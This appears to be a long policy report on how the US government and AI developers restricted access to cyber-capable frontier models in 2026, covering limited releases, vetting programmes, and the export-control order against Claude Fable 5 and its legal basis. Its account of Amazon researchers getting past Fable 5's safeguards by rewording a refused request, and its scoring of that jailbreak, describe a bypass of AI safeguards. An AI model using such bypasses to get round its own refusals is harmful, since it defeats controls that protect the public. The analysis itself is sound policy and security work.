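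Open-weight models are the clearest gap in the reported framework. Officials can restrict such a model only before its release. A review would work much as it would for a closed model, because the developer could give the parameters to the government and partners first and publish them later. Instead, the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. According to Nolan, some companies are unsure whether they can submit an open model at all, and worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Officials told industry in August that they might include open models later.

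Small updates are harder to treat fairly. Suppose Heron scores just below the threshold in January, and a month of extra training takes it just above. Ignoring the change would make little sense, since the AI Security Institute's results for Claude Mythos Preview suggest that a newer version of the same model can do more. But if every update needed its own 30 days, a developer that improved its model every month would always have a version under review. The NSA could rerun its benchmark after each significant update and ask for a full review only when the score rose by a set amount. Neither the order nor the leaked account of the framework contains such a rule.

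Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raise a different problem because they are the same model with different safeguards. If the NSA tests the underlying model, both products are covered. If it tests each product as customers would use it, Fable 5 might score too low to be covered, even though a jailbreak could later unlock the capabilities its safeguards block. Biden's definition of dangerous models avoided this problem because it applied regardless of safeguards. Trump's order refers only to the "cyber capabilities of AI models", which fits a test of the underlying model better. Officials could then consider safeguards when they discuss who should get each version.

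A foreign developer can decline to take part. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The NSA could download an open Chinese model after its release and run the benchmark on it, but a high score would have no consequences under section 3, so the government would have to use other powers. Axios reports that officials have considered trade restrictions on Chinese developers, a public warning against their models, and a rule making American companies that host them liable for breaches. A closed model from an allied country is easier to review, because section 3 does not limit the review to American developers.

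A model that a company uses only internally may never reach the review. The 30 days are counted back from a release to partners, so they have no start date if the developer plans no release. The developer can still ask whether the model is covered, but it has little reason to. Such models can still do serious harm. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face hack was unreleased.

The reported framework might limit a developer's internal use of a model it submits. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and Nolan took this to mean the company's own staff. It could equally mean government employees, since the order requires protection against insiders when the government has access. If Nolan is right, a company that volunteers its best model could be unable to use it for its own research for up to 30 days, a restriction it would avoid by not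 taking part.

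## Limited release to trusted partners

Developers and officials were limiting model releases months before the White House finished its framework. In a limited release, a developer gives a model to selected users first, and to everyone else later or never. Anthropic chose to do this with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. A developer can also sell a model to everyone and reserve a more permissive version for vetted users, as Anthropic has done since June with its paired Fable and Mythos models.

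### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model was better than nearly every human expert at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Anthropic still had to develop safeguards to block its most dangerous outputs. The company planned to try them first on a less capable Opus model. It also expected other developers to build similar models soon, perhaps with less care, and wanted the most important software repaired before they did.

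Project Glasswing gave selected defenders the model for that purpose. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

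Anthropic reported the first results after 45 days, in an update of May 22 also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. These counts come from Anthropic and the organisations using its model, and the total of 10,000 does not show how many flaws had been fixed.

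The figures for open-source software are more useful because outsiders checked some of them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Six security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (about 91%) were real and 1,094 (about 62%) were as serious as the model had estimated.

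Repairs were much slower. By then, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, relays the figures for flaws of every severity. Of the 1,596 reported in 281 projects, 97 had been patched, or about 6%.

Anthropic's explanation was partly that many reports were recent and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system, and several maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies did much better at patching their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a generally available model. So early access seems to help most when the organisation that finds a flaw can also fix it.

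On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners had to meet security requirements before they got the model.

A developer that chooses its own partners has a conflict of interest, because it may favour its best customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have often included major business customers among their partners, according to a CNBC report reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be a better place for projects like Glasswing.

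### Stronger tools for vetted users

A week after the expansion, Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when someone asks Fable 5 about a blocked topic, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Glasswing partners got the less restricted Mythos 5.

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release, but it released Fable 5 seven days later. It may have finished the safeguards that week or played down its progress earlier.

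This approach deprives the public of much less than withholding a model does, because a programmer or a biologist can still use most of the model's abilities. But it depends more on the safeguards, because anyone with an account can try to jailbreak Fable 5, while only people with access to Mythos Preview could try to jailbreak that model.

In October, Anthropic opened its vetting to more applicants by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work. Every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer blocks on cyber requests. Anthropic is moving Glasswing members to a tier called Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, users of the Mythos models must normally let the company keep their data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse. This could be a problem for hospitals or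 banks that hold confidential records.

OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved defenders more freedom than ordinary customers. OpenAI calls the general principle "differentiated access" in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. For ordinary users, if a classifier suspects misuse, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the whole conversation to determine whether to withhold the answer. Repeated warnings can lead to an account review. OpenAI looks beyond the single conversation because a penetration tester and a criminal may ask the same question but are less likely to behave alike over a month. Defenders also trigger these checks, so both companies offer them a separate route.

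### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and chief executive Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect to need government approval for each customer.

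The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. On June 24, Altman also spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. According to Axios, the request was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

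A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to know that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's tests partly supported that description. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three versions, roughly matched Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing. It also found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit in Chromium and Firefox, but did not put together a complete attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but admitted that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model.

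The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing them. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the participants with the government. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company said it supplied names and the government gave feedback. But Altman told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". None of these accounts mentions a customer that officials rejected, so it is unclear whether their feedback amounted to a veto.

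OpenAI cooperated but objected publicly. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. The company argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from customers, foreign partners and the cyber defenders it is supposed to help. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a general release while the government was still designing its framework.

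David Sacks, who had helped to stop the signing in May, also objected. He wrote in a post that Trump had declared a year earlier that America would win the AI race by favouring innovation, and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) treats the post as a sign of a wider split among Trump's supporters in the technology industry.

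The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this in the same article, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, saying, "No such permission is required or granted". The official said decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and pointed to the clause in the June 2 order that rules out mandatory licensing.

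Both statements could be accurate, since OpenAI may have had a legal right to ignore the government but not wanted to use it. But the official's account of the scope of the release is hard to accept, because OpenAI would have launched the model to everyone on June 26 if it had decided alone.

GPT-5.6 went on general sale on July 9, after a 13-day preview. Defenders could not have patched much in that time, because open-source maintainers needed about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and someone must first find and report the flaw. The delay gave officials and OpenAI more time to test the model and its safeguards, which was closer to the reason the source gave.

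### Officials begin choosing the partners

On July 17, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic had previously made those decisions for Glasswing, and OpenAI for Daybreak, its own group of cyber defenders. One of CNBC's sources said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future rollouts. Another said that under Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse announced that week, the White House would decide which companies got access.

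A White House official again replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies cooperate voluntarily. The government later refused to give Protect Democracy records that include messages telling developers which partners could have early access. Those records support CNBC on the main point. The evidence for Gold Eagle's role is much weaker, because it comes from one anonymous source and CISA describes the clearinghouse as dealing with reports of flaws. Constantin (2026) went further than CNBC in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, writing that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists already needed approval.

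Letting the government choose partners has some advantages. As with Gold Eagle, officials can draw on intelligence about whom foreign hackers are studying, and they have no sales targets. They can also see the whole country's infrastructure, while a developer mostly knows its own customers. If officials turn a company down, though, it may lose access to every leading American model, rather than being able to try another developer. Roytburg and Nolan report critics' concern that such a company would have no published criteria to check and nobody to appeal to.

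### Allies and the British testers

The Commerce Department's order of June 12 cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those in allied countries, ten days after Anthropic extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office asked for an exemption, but one source put the chance of special treatment at zero, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 institutions, all American.

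In September the restrictions extended to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting AISI test it first. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that this worried officials in London. On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the United States had tested them, which probably explains Anthropic's decision. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

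The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But Britain's AISI had tested Mythos Preview in the spring and Mythos 5 by August. Either American officials had finished their own tests first, or the policy was newer than the official implied.

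The request looks like a poor way to protect American networks. AISI measures what models can do and is not known to carry out cyberattacks, though wider early access adds some risk of theft. Public understanding would have suffered more, because CAISI no longer publishes and AISI is one of the few independent bodies that still tells outsiders how dangerous a new model is.

The request also came late for some of the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna launched on September 22, two days before the news broke. AISI could presumably still buy access to them like any other customer, but it had lost the chance to find problems before the launch, and perhaps to test versions without safeguards.

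The administration has since dropped the request, according to an October 11 Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can again give AISI early access. That access does not help secure the software of British companies that want the models for defence.

### The autumn releases

By autumn, developers usually sold a guarded model to everyone and offered a more permissive one to vetted users. In September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale but kept Mythos 5.1 for its trusted access programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) adds that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first. On November 9, Anthropic released the next pair the same way. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations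 working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI planned a similar arrangement for Astra.

The government's part in these releases is harder to follow. US officials asked to test GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Opus 5.5 before the British did. But the government does not name the models it treats as covered, so it is unclear whether Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's 5.2 models went through the voluntary review.

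| Model | Who asked for the limit | Stated reason | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Safeguards not strong enough to prevent misuse | Indefinite, from April 7 | No general release; Fable 5 followed nine weeks later |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department | Cyber abilities; national security | Indefinite, from June 9 | More than 100 US institutions allowed access from June 26 |
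| GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices | "Mythos-like" capability; checks on safeguards | 13 days, from June 26 | General release on July 9 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, in coordination with the government | Permissive safeguards meant for cyber and biology work | Indefinite, from September 1 | US organisations first; security teams could apply from October |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Office of the National Cyber Director, for British testers only | Securing US systems first | Under three weeks from the first report to the reported reversal | Public launch on September 22 |
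| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Possible use in cyberattacks or to make dangerous weapons | Indefinite, from November 9 | Vetted organisations can apply; Fable 5.2 open to all |

GPT-5.6 is the only model in the table whose developer delayed general release at the government's request. The longer limits apply to permissive versions, which Anthropic might well have restricted without government pressure.

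### Small firms and open-source maintainers

Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number were only 200,000, the programme would have reached about one in a thousand of them.

There is a good case for starting a limited release with the largest software suppliers. A regional hospital gains more when Microsoft fixes a flaw for every customer than when the hospital's own technician finds one in the same product. But Microsoft will not check the hospital's network settings or the program a contractor wrote for its pharmacy ten years ago, so the hospital needs its own scanner for those.

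Small security companies also object on commercial grounds. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got Mythos Preview at launch, while competitors without it had to sell their services using weaker models. Anthropic tried to narrow the gap by releasing scanning tools that work with its public models, which can already find many flaws. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview, so cost is now less of an obstacle for firms that can pass the vetting.

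A firm that cannot get an American model may use a Chinese one. In an August letter posted by his office, Senator Adam Schiff and his colleagues warned that the administration's unpredictable decisions encouraged companies to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Sacks made much the same point in July, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and nearly caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. The senators and Sacks agree that uncertainty about access helps Chinese developers, though the senators want clear public rules and Sacks wants fewer restrictions.

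Open-source maintainers did receive some help. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, maintainers could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme, and the donations went to groups that support them. Most of the 281 projects on the May dashboard probably encountered Mythos Preview mainly through bug reports. The model could help volunteers check those reports and draft patches, but more engineers would probably help more. Anthropic has begun talking with outside groups about how to expand review and patching of open-source code.

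## The export control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. Within five hours, the company had withdrawn both models from all customers. It had released Fable 5 to the public three days before the order. The order, which lasted 18 days, was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

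### From release to withdrawal

In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards. US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that US officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment before its release on June 9, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

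That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, got past the safeguards by rewording a request that Fable 5 had refused. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

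Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat that they did not describe. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence to make either model available to anyone abroad or to a foreign national in the United States, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply.

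Export rules treat lawful permanent residents like citizens, so the order did not cover them. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality. This was harder still because many business customers had built Claude into their own software. Greenberg Traurig points out that a foreign employee of an American company could use Fable 5 through an internal tool without logging in to Anthropic. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed on sale.

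Some officials had wanted export controls before Amazon's researchers found anything. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign organisation's access. A source close to Anthropic said the company had not needed the threat to cut that organisation off.

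Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in a dispute before the June order. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. A White House official told Axios that the dispute had nothing to do with the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

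### How serious was the bypass?

Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through someone else. David Sacks gave a fuller public account the next day, in a post described by Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that users could get past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. Officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government acted "reluctantly". Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

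Anthropic replied that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic states that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same ones. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw. All eight models Anthropic tried could do this too:

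- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7

Kimi's success matters most for Lutnick's argument, because if a Chinese model can do the same work, American export controls cannot keep that particular ability from Chinese intelligence.

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. She says in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. By her account, they did not show Fable 5 finding zero-days in widely used software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), summarising press coverage, gives a more alarming description of a way to reach Mythos's unrestricted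 abilities, including finding zero-days and writing working exploits. Moussouris's account deserves more weight because she had read the report, but readers could not check it.

Moussouris also thought Fable 5 should have answered the researchers' requests, because defenders need a model that can repair faulty code and test the repair. But a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could learn from the same answer. Anthropic had classed such requests as probably harmless but blocked them as a precaution. It said the bypass had not enabled anything more dangerous, such as building a chain of exploits.

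The government's best reply is that Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in one report. Mythos-class models are much better than older ones at hard tasks, so a bypass that gives ordinary results on simple code might give unusual ones on a well-defended program. Nobody has shown that this bypass did so, but once the government learned that the safeguards could be bypassed, it had some reason to worry about what else might get through.

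More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross to lift the order. They wrote that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They noted that the government had not restricted OpenAI's comparable tools. The signatories know the field well, but they were losing a tool they used. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. An administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar Mythos set.

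### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. Both could be describing the same calls, since Anthropic's officials were arguing that the technique was simple and worked on other models, and a worried listener could easily have taken that as a refusal.

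The 90-minute deadline also left Anthropic too little time to fix the model, which was Sacks's alternative to withdrawing it. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to train a new safeguard and work through the evidence with the government, so on Friday afternoon it could realistically only withdraw the model or leave it running. It could, however, have paused Fable 5 for a weekend while its staff examined the report. One source told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had done so.

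Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the jailbreak. If Chinese access was the main concern, Anthropic's arguments on Friday did not address it, and no comparison with GPT-5.5 would have helped.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export control bureau (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, assessed models.

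### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington within two days of the order, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). The questions included whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard and what would persuade it to restore access.

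On June 26, Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic could provide it without a licence to organisations on an approved list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left Fable 5 restricted. Mythos 5 may have come back first, despite its weaker safeguards, because officials could check a list of organisations but not the public.

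By then Anthropic was working on a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique. If each attempt to use it had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting at least one answer in about 69 attempts. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, and Anthropic's monitoring could detect an attacker who makes dozens of blocked requests.

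The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that any fix would have this effect, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that it hurts smaller organisations most, because few of them will qualify for Mythos. Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked requests, which limits the harm to defenders. It also limits the benefit of the fix, because Opus 4.8 had matched Fable 5 when Anthropic tested it on Amazon's findings. An attacker may get much the same answer from Opus 4.8 unless that model's own safeguards block the request.

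CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the original safeguards, the department's own testers rated them more highly than Lutnick did when he signed the order. But the researchers may have reached that view only after June 12, and strong safeguards can still have a gap.

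Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- **Earlier access.** Chosen agencies will get models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's staff will work alongside the testers.
- **Faster warnings.** The company will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, give them new safeguards to test, and share its threat reports before publishing them. It will also take part in the federal vulnerability clearinghouse.
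- **People and computing power.** It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and set aside computing capacity for federal testing.
- **A common standard.** It will help the government and other developers to write voluntary security and testing standards for the whole industry.

Anthropic was already doing some of this, having worked with federal testers for nearly two years. Unlike Executive Order 14409, the promise of early access covers safeguards and dangers other than hacking. But Anthropic set no minimum number of days for the tests and no penalty for missing them. Lutnick mentioned in his June 26 letter that the company had agreed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, so the promises probably helped get the controls lifted, though neither side has said they were a condition.

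Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The two sides had argued about how serious the jailbreak was without an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Two cover what an attacker gains, and the others cover how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. The scores below apply Anthropic's definitions to the public accounts of Amazon's finding.

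| Criterion | What gets a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts, compared with tools they already have | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right: other models found the same flaws |
| Breadth | One technique works for many different offensive tasks | Low: it unlocked one kind of security work |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try and takes little effort to turn into an attack | Medium: the request was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps afterwards |
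| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique, or it is already public | High: it needed no special knowledge, and the press described it within days |

The overall result depends on how the scores are combined, which Anthropic's proposal does not specify. If each criterion runs from 1 to 4 and a reviewer gives this case 1, 1, 3 and 4, adding the scores gives 9 out of 16, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them gives 12 out of 256, which looks trivial. Multiplying seems to fit the proposal's purpose better, because a famous and easy jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should not cause much alarm.

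A scale like this would have made the argument between officials and Anthropic more specific, but would not have settled it. They could have disagreed about capability gain by comparing Fable 5 with different tools or testing it on harder programs. The choice of scorer also matters, since a developer has a commercial reason to give jailbreaks of its own models low scores. None of the four criteria covers who is likely to use the jailbreak. Lutnick's stated concern was foreign military intelligence, whose hackers have the skill and time to use a technique that would be worthless to an amateur.

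Anthropic says it will start deploying a first response to the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them. It is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, and it has opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. Officials could use the same channel to send Anthropic a report like Amazon's before resorting to export controls.

### The legal basis

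The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. To act quickly against one transaction, BIS can send a single company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for a named item from then on. The department does not publish the letter or invite comments first. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

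Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

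The order was much broader than the second provision suggests. It covered a nurse in Toronto who used Fable 5 to tidy up a report in the same way as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for extending such a control to every foreigner in the world. The government could answer that spies use front companies in friendly countries, and that Chinese developers have reached Claude through networks of fake accounts. That is a stronger argument for checking customers more carefully than for cutting off all foreign users.

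The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2) requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said an is-informed letter did not need one. His answer explains how BIS understands its letters but does not clearly answer the question about section 4817.

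### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, they send a prompt and get text back, but the model stays on a server. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's parameters, its answers, and access to the running model.

The parameters fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The Biden administration put the parameters of some models under export control in January 2025, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A control on parameters would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix the safeguards.

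The export rules more plausibly cover the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so detailed instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, while answers on unrelated subjects would not. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone to build. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework, but that it could justify a ban on all access only by showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

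Lutnick treated access itself as an export. Under the export rules, a transfer inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if it releases technology or source code, such as when someone hands controlled source code to a foreign engineer in California. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS explained in 2016 that neither briefly seeing an item nor having potential access to it is necessarily a release. Fable 5 users never see the model's parameters or code.

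BIS had also told companies for years that using software over the internet was generally not an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises three advisory opinions:

| Year | Question | BIS's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | If a customer uses a cloud company's computers to create controlled data and then exports it, is the cloud company the exporter? | No |
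| 2011 | Does the cloud company need export licences for foreign technicians who can access customers' controlled data? | No |
| 2014 | Is it an export of software when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it? | No |

Of the three BIS opinions, the one from 2014 addresses the case most like Fable 5, and companies that sell online software to foreigners have relied on it ever since. All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June. They do not settle the matter, because each answers one company's question about a particular set of facts, and in 2014 BIS was not considering a program that could write exploits.

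Commerce's strongest argument for treating access as a release may be distillation. If enough access lets a rival produce an approximate copy of a model, the government could argue that access gives away the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, but the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. That comparison seems to weaken the government's case. A court might still give weight to the scale of distillation, but most users of Fable 5 were not distilling it.

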